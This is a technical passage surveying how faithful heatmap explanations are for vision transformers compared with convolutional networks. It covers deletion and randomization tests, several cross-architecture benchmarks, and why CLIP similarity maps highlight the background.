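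Using removals does not guarantee a good score. RISE and leave-one-out did worse than the LRP code on ImageNette deletion. GradSkip, which doesn't use removals, scored 0.45 on insertion minus deletion, slightly above TIS's 0.42, although its developers probably tuned it on the test images. A good deletion score for ViT Shapley or TIS therefore shows that the method estimates the effects of removal well, which is useful. But it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score for a method that never used removals, because the method and the test share assumptions about what a missing patch is.

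### A breast MRI case study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much such choices matter on medical scans. Their model classifies breast MRI volumes as no lesion, benign or malignant. A vision transformer from the DINO family processes each two-dimensional slice, and a second transformer combines the slices. The model reached 57% accuracy on 116 test samples.

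The comparison covered seven methods: last-layer attention, rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM, Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and HiResCAM. Grad-SAM weights attention by class gradients, and gradient attention rollout applies the same weighting within rollout. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, whereas Grad-CAM averages the gradients first. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for four kinds of removal, and lower is better.

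| Method | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scores about the same as random order. The black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans, so even a few of these patches may have pushed every image towards the same prediction. If so, the confidence in the correct class, averaged over the three classes, would be one third, which is close to the scores in the black-patch column. Attention masking separates the methods from random order most clearly.

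Grad-CAM leads in some columns and gradient attention rollout in others, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. On other measures, Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117). The gap between these two and the other methods in the table is more reliable, except with black patches. HiResCAM's result is surprising because the method keeps each patch's own gradient, which Grad-CAM discards.

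Class-specific maps also had an advantage over attention maps, which Poolpol and colleagues measured by averaging the gradient-based maps over the three classes. With attention masking, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for gradient attention rollout. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413, so the gradient-based maps lost their lead over attention. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative ones, so losing the class information may not explain the whole change.

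### Randomizing the model's weights

A randomization test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what those weights had learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018, before vision transformers existed.

Few studies have applied randomization tests to transformers, and most of those did so to check a newly proposed method. Xie and colleagues report that ViT-CX passes. *Thermodynamics-inspired Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a two-stage version that randomizes blocks 9 to 11 of a ViT, then blocks 3 to 11, to check that the explanations differ from those for the trained model.

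For some methods, the formula determines the result of the randomization test. Raw attention and rollout never use the classifier's final layer, so randomizing only that layer leaves their maps unchanged, even though it changes every class score. Methods that remove parts of the input pass easily because they use the model's output. But passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a program that drew new random noise each time would also produce a different map after randomization.

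## Whether vision transformers give more faithful heatmaps than convolutional networks

Neither design has a consistent advantage in published comparisons, partly because the studies compare different things. Some apply the same heatmap method to both designs, others compare the best method for each, and a few try to test whether one design is harder to explain regardless of method. These comparisons can give different answers. If Grad-CAM fails on a transformer that another method explains well, Grad-CAM is a poor fit for that model. If every method does poorly, the model may combine evidence from many patches in ways that one score per patch cannot express.

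### Thirteen methods on eight models

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark of 13 heatmap methods on eight pretrained classifiers. It uses 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet annotated with object outlines, and every heatmap explains the class the model predicted. Grad-CAM uses the normalized input of the last block for ViT-B/16, as is usual, and the final feature map for the other models.

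The pointing game in this benchmark counts any point inside the rectangle around the object as a hit. These rectangles cover 59% of the average image, and a random point scored 0.61. The outline scores in the table are the share of the heatmap's total value that falls within the object's exact outline, for which a random map would score 0.18.

| Model | Design | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM++, pointing game | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
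|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global attention | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention in windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Local and global attention in turn | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
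| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

VarGrad adds noise to the image many times and maps how much the gradient varies at each pixel.

Grad-CAM scores only slightly lower on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, but on EfficientViT-B2 its highest-scoring pixel does no better than a random point. A heatmap can also get a perfect pointing-game score with much of its total outside the object. On Swin-B, the highest-scoring pixel always fell inside the rectangle around the object, but only about half of the heatmap's total was within the object's outline.

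Most other methods' scores fell more than Grad-CAM's did. Across the 11 methods that run on both models, the average pointing-game score is 0.92 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on ViT-B/16. Integrated gradients fell from 0.92 to 0.64, close to the random score.

The other two methods, AttnLRP and rollout, ran only on ViT-B/16, where they scored 0.83 and 0.64. Rollout was also the most stable method on that model, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09, compared with 0.93 for AttnLRP and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. But its maps were nearly flat, so they had little room to change.

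The differences between models shrink when each is explained with its best method. Nishankar and colleagues computed outline scores for six gradient and CAM methods, and the best score was 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.56 on ViT-B/16. Across all eight models, the best score ranged from 0.51 to 0.60. By this measure of localization, transformers are about as easy to explain as the convolutional network if the method suits the model.

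A researcher can't pick that method from results on convolutional networks alone. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each model by pointing-game score and compared the rankings. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.48, which rises to about 0.73 without Grad-CAM++, so Grad-CAM++ accounts for much of the disagreement between those two models.

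The benchmark cannot show that the type of attention caused these differences. Nishankar and colleagues did not match the models' sizes, which range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and they ran each experiment with one random seed. They also did not search for the best layer for Grad-CAM, so another layer might work better on EfficientViT.

### Grad-CAM under linear attention

Linear attention replaces the softmax with a simple function $\phi$ of each query and key, which allows the program to multiply the keys and values first. Leaving out the scaling factors, the formulas for ordinary and linear attention are

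$$\text{softmax}(qk^\top)\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi(q)\,\big(\phi(k)^\top v\big)$$

The second calculation never forms the attention matrix (the table of weights between tokens), so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of the square of that number. It also leaves rollout with no attention matrix to use.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that linear attention evens out the final features by giving every position access to the whole image. On 20 images, EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much between positions as Swin's did (coefficient of variation 0.29 versus 0.56). Grad-CAM then produced a sharp peak in the wrong place.

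Access to the whole image cannot be a sufficient explanation, because ViT-B/16 has it in every block and Swin has it in its last stage at this image size, yet Grad-CAM finds the object on both. The flatter features are a more direct explanation, although 20 images don't establish what made them flat. EfficientViT-B2 itself seems to respond to the object, since integrated gradients scored 0.90 on it and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.92.

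*HiLRP*, also by Nishankar and colleagues, gives a different reason: linear attention leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. This contradicts the August benchmark, which reports finding a 7 by 7 map, the same size as Swin's.

The two papers are also not independent evidence that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. *HiLRP*'s four authors all worked on the benchmark, both papers use ImageNet-S, and their Grad-CAM scores are identical on all eight shared models. *HiLRP* reports using 100 images for its full comparison, while the benchmark reports 1,000. With 100 images, a score of 0.55 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between EfficientViT-B2's score and a random point's would be even less meaningful.

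### Grad-CAM++ on transformers

Grad-CAM++ is a 2018 extension of Grad-CAM that gives some positions more weight than others when it combines the gradients in a channel. For position $(i,j)$ of feature map $F^k$, the weight is

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial F^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial F^k_{ij})^2} + \displaystyle\sum_{a,b}F^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 y^c}{(\partial F^k_{ij})^3}}$$

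Grad-CAM++ was among the best methods on ResNet-50 but scored below a random point on ViT-B/16. Its heatmaps were also less stable there, with a max-sensitivity of 17.2 compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues repeated the stability test on 100 images and found that a few extreme values raised the mean on ViT-B/16 to 18.1, while the median was 2.0 and the highest value 523. On MaxViT, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images. On Swin and PVT-v2, it was as stable as Grad-CAM.

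They attribute the instability to the denominator. They argue that under global attention, the sum contains many terms of different signs, which can cancel the first term and leave the denominator near zero. Windowed attention would keep the sum local and the denominator safely positive.

This account is inconsistent with where the maps are taken from. In every model except ViT-B/16, the chosen feature map comes after the last attention step, so the derivatives at that map depend on the classifier that follows. The kind of attention in earlier layers therefore cannot determine the form of these derivatives, even in MaxViT.

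The sign of the activations may matter more. The usual derivation of Grad-CAM++ passes the class score through an exponential and treats the rest of the network as linear. The second and third derivatives then become powers of the ordinary gradient $g$, and the weight simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2 + g\,S_k}, \qquad S_k = \sum_{a,b}F^k_{ab}$$

Grad-CAM++ weights the gradient $g$ at each position by $1/(2 + gS_k)$, where $S_k$ is the sum of channel $k$'s activations. In ResNet-50, the denominator is always at least 2, because a ReLU keeps the activations from being negative and Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients. A ViT's normalized tokens can be negative, so the denominator can be close to zero. With a gradient of 0.02 and a sum of −99, the denominator is 0.02 and the weight is 50. If a tiny change to the image moves the sum to −101, the weight becomes −50. Swin's tokens can be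 negative too, but its gradient at each position is the classifier weight divided by 49, so $gS_k$ is that weight times the channel's average activation. This product may be too small to bring the denominator near zero.

Plain Grad-CAM's results in the stability test also depended on the software. Its average max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with pytorch-grad-cam and 0.27 with the researchers' own minimal version. A difference that large makes it hard to say how stable Grad-CAM is on this model.

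### Faithfulness in the same benchmark

Localization cannot show whether heatmaps are more faithful, so Nishankar and colleagues also used two faithfulness scores. The first, faithfulness correlation, compares heatmap scores with the effect of altering pixels. A test across the eight models found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The researchers altered 20 sets of pixels per image, but each set contained only 224 of the 50,176 pixels, which may be too few to affect a prediction.

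The second score, the faithfulness estimate, compares heatmap scores with the changes in the output when 448 pixels at a time are hidden. All 11 methods that run on both models scored higher on ResNet-50 (average 0.10) than on ViT-B/16 (average about zero). This suggests the transformer is harder to explain, but it could also mean it copes better with missing pixels. The score did not reliably separate the methods either (p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests). Minus signs were also removed from all the heatmaps, so evidence against the predicted class counted as evidence for it.

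### Removing parts from synthetic birds

A fairer comparison would use images from which parts can be removed without leaving a hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides such a dataset, with rendered images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the renderer can leave out any part. The researchers trained the models on 50,000 images and removed random parts from half of them, so the models had already seen incomplete birds before the tests. Each incomplete image was labelled with every species that matched the visible parts.

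One test removes each part of the bird in turn and records how far the class score falls. The part-ranking score is the rank correlation between these falls and the heatmap's totals over the same parts, rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation. A second test, for class contrast, takes two species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, draws a heatmap for each species, and checks whether each map favours the parts its own species shares. Guessing would score about 0.5. A third group of tests checks whether the heatmap identifies enough of the parts that the prediction needs without including irrelevant ones. The overall score is the average of the three results.

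| Method | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, ViT-B/16 | Part ranking, VGG16 | Part ranking, ResNet-50 | Part ranking, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Input times gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
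| Rollout | – | – | 0.52 | – | – | 0.76 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | – | – | 0.86 | – | – | 0.74 |

The best overall scores are 0.86 for VGG16, 0.81 for ResNet-50 and 0.86 for ViT-B/16. Retraining the models as a check changed the transformer's overall scores by up to 0.04, so its lead over ResNet-50 is small. The transformer has a clearer lead in the part-ranking scores, which are closest to a direct measure of faithfulness. Three of the four methods that ran on every model ranked the parts better on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. The two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the transformer.

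Grad-CAM's overall score on ViT-B/16 is low mainly because it scored 0.48 on class contrast, no better than guessing. The 2020 method scored 0.95. Hesse and colleagues cite Chefer and colleagues for their ViT version of Grad-CAM, so they probably used the version that weights attention heads, and token Grad-CAM might do better. Rollout draws the same map for every class, so its overall score counts class contrast as zero.

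### Removing patches from photographs

The same team then ran a similar test on real photographs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each ImageNet image into 16 large patches and deleted one at a time. For image $x_n$, let $h_{n,m}$ be the heatmap's total over patch $m$ and $x_n^{(m)}$ the image without that patch. The score averages a rank correlation $r$ over all $M$ images:

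$$\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M} r\Big(\big\langle h_{n,m}\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16},\;\big\langle y^c(x_n)-y^c(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16}\Big)$$

The score suits comparisons between models because it depends only on the order of the patches. If one model's class scores were all twice as large, every drop would double but the correlation would stay the same. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on a set of images, half of which had one random patch missing, so that the gap itself would not distort its class scores.

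Fine-tuning changed which method scored highest on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.34 to 0.24, while a version of integrated gradients that starts from random colours stayed at 0.26. Part of Grad-CAM's lead in the original model had therefore come from the model's reaction to unfamiliar gaps.

Hesse and colleagues found that methods generally scored highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on ViT-B/16. On the transformer, Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method tied for first place with the random-colour version of integrated gradients, while rollout ranked in the middle. The order of the methods stayed fairly stable across the three models, unlike in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in their models, methods and measures, so the results are compatible.

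These scores are the clearest evidence that a transformer can be harder to explain, but transformer design may not be the cause. Among ResNets, scores fell steadily as depth increased from 18 to 152 layers, and most methods also did worse on a wider ResNet-50. More accurate models tended to score lower, and ViT-B/16 was the most accurate of the three (83%, versus 77% for ResNet-50 and 72% for VGG-16).

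The transformer also depends less on any one patch. Deleting the patch that mattered most in each image lowered accuracy by 18 points for ViT-B/16, 23 for ResNet-50 and 26 for VGG-16. When deletions have smaller effects, their ranking may depend more on small, irregular differences that no heatmap could be expected to predict.

BagNet, a convolutional network that classifies separate regions of 33 by 33 pixels and averages the results, scored 0.80, far above any method on ResNet-50. It combines evidence from distant regions only by adding it up, which a heatmap can represent exactly. The faithfulness of a heatmap may therefore depend more on how much the model mixes information across the image than on whether it uses convolution or attention. BagNet was also the least accurate model tested, at 68% after fine-tuning.

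ViT-B/16 had better part rankings than ResNet-50 on the synthetic birds, but ResNet-50 did better on photographs. Each part of a synthetic bird supplies distinct evidence about its species, whereas neighbouring regions of a photograph often repeat the same evidence. This could explain the reversal, although neither study tested it.

### Matching the method to the model

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, argue that a heatmap is more faithful when the method that produces it matches how the model reads out its answer. They call this the native-readout hypothesis. Rollout should therefore suit a ViT, which gathers information in its class token through attention. Swin averages a final spatial map, so Grad-CAM should work better there, as it does for convolutional networks.

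They trained four models to classify wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a disc of silicon are faulty. Eight of the nine classes are fault patterns, and the ninth is for wafers without a pattern. They then ran deletion tests in which they either set pixels to the background value of zero or replaced them with pixels from a blurred version of the image. Lower deletion scores are better. The first column averages three training runs, and the other two come from a single run.

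| Model and method | Set to zero | Blurred | RISE on the same model, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

When deletion set pixels to zero, ViT-Tiny with rollout had by far the best score, even though it classified the wafers less accurately than the other models. When deletion blurred the pixels instead, ResNet-18 came first. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of faults leaves enough of it visible for the model to recognize. They conclude that a faithfulness score is specific to the combination of model, method and way of removing pixels.

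In the RISE column, where the same method is used for all four models, most of the difference between them disappears. The transformer and the convolutional networks were about equally easy to explain on this task, and the large gap came from the methods. RISE also beat every method recommended under the hypothesis, but it required running the model 4,000 times per image.

The gap between methods may come mostly from the resolution of their heatmaps rather than from how the models read out their answers. On these 64-pixel images, ViT-Tiny has a grid of 16 by 16 patches, while Swin-Tiny's final map has only four cells, too few to isolate a small cluster of faulty chips. The convolutional networks probably have equally coarse final maps, since their Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted much the same quarter of the wafer whatever the fault. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that map resolution and the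 directness of the readout vary together in their experiment.

In one illustration, they also show a blank Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny and describe it as expected for a model that isn't convolutional. But Grad-CAM produces a blank map when it is applied to the output of the last block in a class-token ViT. Applying it to the input of that block would normally give a usable map.

In a smaller test on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with outlined defects, ViT-Tiny with rollout fell from first place to last. The models were pretrained on ImageNet and had to tell defective objects from good ones. With 200 defective images and one training run, the deletion scores were 0.413 for ResNet-18, 0.509 for Swin-Tiny and 0.671 for DenseNet-121, all with Grad-CAM, and 0.770 for ViT-Tiny with rollout. RISE no longer gave the models similar scores, which ranged from 0.656 to 0.938. Erasing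 part of a photograph may itself look like a defect, which would keep the model's confidence in "defective" high even after the real defect had gone. Rollout's maps for ViT-Tiny still overlapped best with the outlined defects, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other models.

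## Why CLIP heatmaps often highlight the background

CLIP can compare an image with any text, so a heatmap for it should show which parts of the image match the text. The simplest heatmap, drawn from the final patch tokens, usually ranks the background above the object that the text names. These tokens have no effect on CLIP's score. Researchers have proposed several causes and fixes for the problem.

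### How CLIP scores an image against a text

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the web. Its image encoder turns a picture into one vector, and its text encoder turns a caption into another vector of the same length. In the transformer versions, the image vector $f$ comes from the final class token, which CLIP normalizes and multiplies by a learned projection matrix $W$. The text vector $t$ comes from the last token of the text. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

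$$s = \frac{f\cdot t}{\|f\|\,\|t\|}, \qquad f = W\,\text{LN}(z^{\text{CLS}})$$

Training uses batches of $N$ matching pairs. For each image, it raises the score of the correct caption relative to the other captions in the batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{image}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a learned temperature. The full loss averages this with the same expression computed for each caption over the images.

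To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". If the cosine similarities are 0.28 and 0.22 and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 99.8%, so small differences in similarity matter.

A similarity map applies the same calculation to every final patch token instead of the class token:

$$M_i = \cos\big(W\,\text{LN}(z^i),\,t\big)$$

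The program arranges the values in a grid, enlarges it and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. It needs no gradients.

### The inverted maps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* that CLIP heatmaps tend to highlight the background rather than the named object. They measured this with score contrast, the map's average value on the object minus its average elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative score means the map's values are higher on average in the background than on the object.

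The problem affects both CLIP's ResNets and its vision transformers. The ResNets end in attention pooling, which uses the average of all positions as a query to collect information from each position. The follow-up study, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested two ResNets and three vision transformers on four datasets. The contrast was negative in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from −10 to −28.

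The 2022 study also introduced RCLIP, which reverses the map by replacing each value $M$ with $1-M$. This always flips the sign of the contrast, but it doesn't guarantee more overlap with the outlined objects. On VOC photographs with ViT-B/16, that overlap rose from 17.5% to 36.3%, compared with 29.3% for Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method. These figures use the best threshold for each image, chosen using the annotations. The unreversed maps scored between 17.3% and 18.0% for all five models, as would be expected if the best available mask was often close to the whole image.

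Other groups have since found the same reversal. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, ranked the 576 patches of each image by their similarity to a phrase describing one object, and the object's patches were concentrated near the bottom. *AnchorPrune* (2026) uses the negated similarity to choose which image tokens a multimodal assistant should keep, because this worked better than the original similarity. It does not claim that the maps are always inverted.

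### Proposed causes

In 2022, Li and colleagues attributed the background highlighting to pooling, the step that condenses all positions into one vector. They first tried an image encoder initialised with DINO's weights. Its attention outlined objects better, but its map still highlighted the background more than the objects. They then froze CLIP's encoders and trained new projection layers on 3 million captioned images, using three kinds of pooling. The contrast was −13.9 with attention pooling, −4.1 with average pooling and 16.7 with max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each channel.

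Their explanation is that averaging shifts features to the wrong regions. For each of 512 channels, they found the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. Compared with max pooling, attention pooling moved this location between object and background in about 38% of channels. But the patch closest to the average may not be the one that contributed most to it. For example, if a channel has the value 10 on an object patch and 4 and 0 on two background patches, the average is 4.7. The closest patch is the one with 4, although the object patch supplied most of the total.

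The pooling experiment is better evidence. With average pooling, every patch affects the new score, yet the map still slightly favoured the background, so background patches in CLIP's last layer may hold information about the whole image, as high-norm tokens do.

In 2023, Li and colleagues examined the attention layers. A patch's query and key come from different learned matrices, and they argued that matching the two links patches with unlike content. When they replaced this matching in the last layer alone, the contrast on the Pascal Context dataset rose from −16.7 to 29.1. They also measured how much attention from the highest-scoring patch in the map fell on the object. This test is weaker because that patch is often already in the background when the map is inverted.

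They also suspected the feed-forward layers, because the last layer's output for the class token was further from the correct text than the complete image vector was from incorrect texts. They found that an empty text produces a map much like the scattered noise in the maps for real labels, so some of what a map for "dog" shows is common to all texts.

In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead blamed the residual connection in the last block. They used CLIP's patch vectors to label every region of the COCO-Stuff images and measured the overlap with the correct regions. The overlap was 4.4% for the sum of the residual and attention outputs, 11.6% for the attention output alone and 0.01% for the residual alone. In the residual vectors, a few channels have very large values at most positions, so the vectors point in similar directions and cosine similarity barely distinguishes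 them.

*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the reversal through the last block of ViT-B/16 by comparing several vectors at each patch with the name of an object in the photograph. The table shows how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's box, and the average similarity inside the box minus the average outside.

| Vector compared with the text | Highest patch in the box | Inside minus outside |
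|---|---|---|
| Block input | 15.7% | −0.013 |
| Attention output | 48.9% | 0.091 |
| Input plus attention output | 19.2% | −0.043 |
| Feed-forward output | 26.2% | 0.002 |
| Block output | 19.9% | −0.042 |
| Patch's contribution to the class token | 65.7% | 0.275 |

The ordinary query-key attention already favours the object, so it can't be inverting the map in this block. The map inverts when the model adds the residual. The sum can score lower than both of its parts because normalization rescales it by a different amount at each patch. The feed-forward layer barely changes the map, and replacing its output with the same average vector at every patch left the map just as inverted (−0.046).

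The residual connection cannot be the whole cause either, because the ResNet version has none in its attention pooling and its maps are still inverted. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, note this difference and give a reason that covers both designs: training used only the output for the global query, so the outputs at individual positions never had to match a text.

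### CLIP Surgery

CLIP Surgery, the method from the 2023 study, repairs the map without training and in three steps. The first replaces query-key attention with value-value attention:

$$\text{softmax}(s\,VV^\top)\,V$$

Here $s$ is the model's scaling factor. Each patch now draws mostly on patches with similar value vectors, including itself.

The second step adds a parallel path through the network. Changing the attention in several layers of the original path would alter the input to every later layer, and this version reached a contrast of only −7.7 on Pascal Context. CLIP Surgery therefore lets the original path run unchanged. From block 7 onward, the second path adds up the outputs that value-value attention produces from the original path's tokens:

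$$\hat x_{i+1} = \hat x_i + f_{VV}(x_i)$$

The second path starts from the original tokens at block 7 and has no feed-forward layers. Including these layers lowered the contrast from 34.3 to 32.3, so they account for only a small part of the problem.

The third step subtracts what the texts have in common. Li and colleagues describe it channel by channel, but adding up the channels gives a simpler formula for patch $i$ and text $t$, where $K$ is the number of texts:

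$$S_{i,t} = \cos(x_i,t) - \frac1K\sum_{u=1}^{K} w_u\cos(x_i,u)$$

The weights $w_u$ average 1 and are higher for texts that match the whole image well. Suppose a patch on a dog has cosines of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 with "dog", "cat" and "sky", and a patch of bare wall has 0.27 with all three. In the original map for "dog", the wall scores higher than the dog. With equal weights, subtracting each patch's mean cosine leaves 0.05 for the dog and 0 for the wall. The heatmap for "dog" therefore depends on which other texts are in the list. If there is only one text, the method subtracts the map for an empty text instead.

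| Model | VOC contrast, CLIP | VOC contrast, CLIP Surgery | VOC overlap, CLIP | VOC overlap, CLIP Surgery | COCO contrast, CLIP | COCO contrast, CLIP Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −27.9 | 44.6 | 17.8 | 53.9 | −19.2 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.5 | 44.1 | 18.1 | 52.5 | −17.3 | 35.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | −24.1 | 41.2 | 17.6 | 51.1 | −21.0 | 31.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | −19.9 | 41.6 | 17.4 | 55.8 | −23.4 | 35.4 |
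| ViT-L/14 | −24.4 | 34.9 | 17.2 | 54.5 | −27.5 | 32.5 |

The contrast also became positive for every model on ImageNet images and Pascal Context. Most of the improvement came from the first two steps. On Pascal Context with ViT-B/16, they raised the contrast from −16.7 to 31.2, and the subtraction added about three points.

The next table compares methods on ViT-B/16. ECLIP, from the 2022 study, trains new projection layers with max pooling, using DINO's attention to emphasize objects.

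| Method | ImageNet overlap | ImageNet contrast | VOC overlap | VOC contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity map | 27.9 | −18.8 | 17.4 | −19.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.6 | −11.1 | 17.9 | −14.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 43.4 | 6.8 | 30.6 | 6.8 |
| Partial LRP | 46.8 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 8.9 |
| RCLIP (reversed map) | 48.0 | 16.1 | 37.4 | 18.5 |
| ECLIP | 58.6 | 26.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| CLIP Surgery | 62.4 | 36.5 | 55.8 | 41.6 |

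Both scores measure localization, so the table shows which heatmaps find the named object but not which of them reflect CLIP's score.

### MaskCLIP and later training-free methods

MaskCLIP, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes a smaller change. CLIP's attention pooling produces the image vector as a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mathcal F(v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$, $v_i$ is its value vector and $\mathcal F$ is a linear layer. MaskCLIP compares each $\mathcal F(v_i)$ directly with the text. These vectors are the material from which CLIP builds its image vector, so they are more likely to match text than the final patch outputs are. For a ViT, the method does the same with the last block's value vectors.

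Later methods bring back some mixing between patches. SCLIP (2024) matches queries with queries and keys with keys. ClearCLIP uses query-query attention and drops the last block's residual connection and feed-forward layer. TraceCLIP also restricts query-query attention so that information doesn't flow between regions that seem to belong to different categories. Liu and colleagues list these average overlaps, in percent, for labelling every region in five datasets:

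| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| TraceCLIP | 39.8 | 39.0 |

SCLIP, which keeps the residual connection, loses far more performance than ClearCLIP on the larger model, ViT-L/14. This supports Lan and colleagues' finding that the residual vectors in ViT-L/14 are much longer than in the smaller model.

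These scores don't directly test whether heatmaps are inverted, because labelling a region means finding the text that best matches a patch, while a heatmap shows which patches best match a text. If a background patch has high cosine similarity with every text, its label may still be correct, but it will appear red in every heatmap. When Liu and colleagues used the last block's value vectors directly, average overlap was 26.3%, compared with 11.9% for the final patch tokens. Yet the highest-scoring patch fell inside the named object's box only 21.8% of the time, little better than the 19.9% for the final tokens.

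### Whether the inverted map explains CLIP's score

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Grad-ECLIP* that similarity maps can highlight features the prediction doesn't use, because CLIP's score uses only the class token. They also argue that adding layers or changing the architecture makes an explanation harder to interpret. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that need training, and present CLIP Surgery as an explanation of the original model because it keeps all of CLIP's weights. But CLIP Surgery's heatmap comes from the second path, which has no effect on CLIP's score.

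The last row of the *TraceCLIP* table offers a way to check the first objection, because it uses vectors that do affect the score. For each patch, Liu and colleagues took what the class token received from it in the last attention step:

$$C_i = W\sum_{h} a_i^h\,W_{OV}^h\,\text{LN}(x_i)$$

Here $a_i^h$ is the class token's attention weight on patch $i$ in head $h$, and $W_{OV}^h$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Calculating these contributions leaves CLIP's computation unchanged. The patch whose contribution best matched the text was inside the object's box 65.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% when using the final patch tokens. For ViT-L/14, the figures were 68.9% and 14.0%. An image can thus have an inverted similarity map even when the contributions to the class token match the text best on the object.

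This is strong evidence that the inverted map is computed from the wrong vectors, but it covers one attention step at a time and doesn't account for how patches had mixed before that step. In ViT-B/16, the result was similar for the two preceding blocks (62.7% and 60.9%) but fell to 38.4% for the block before those.

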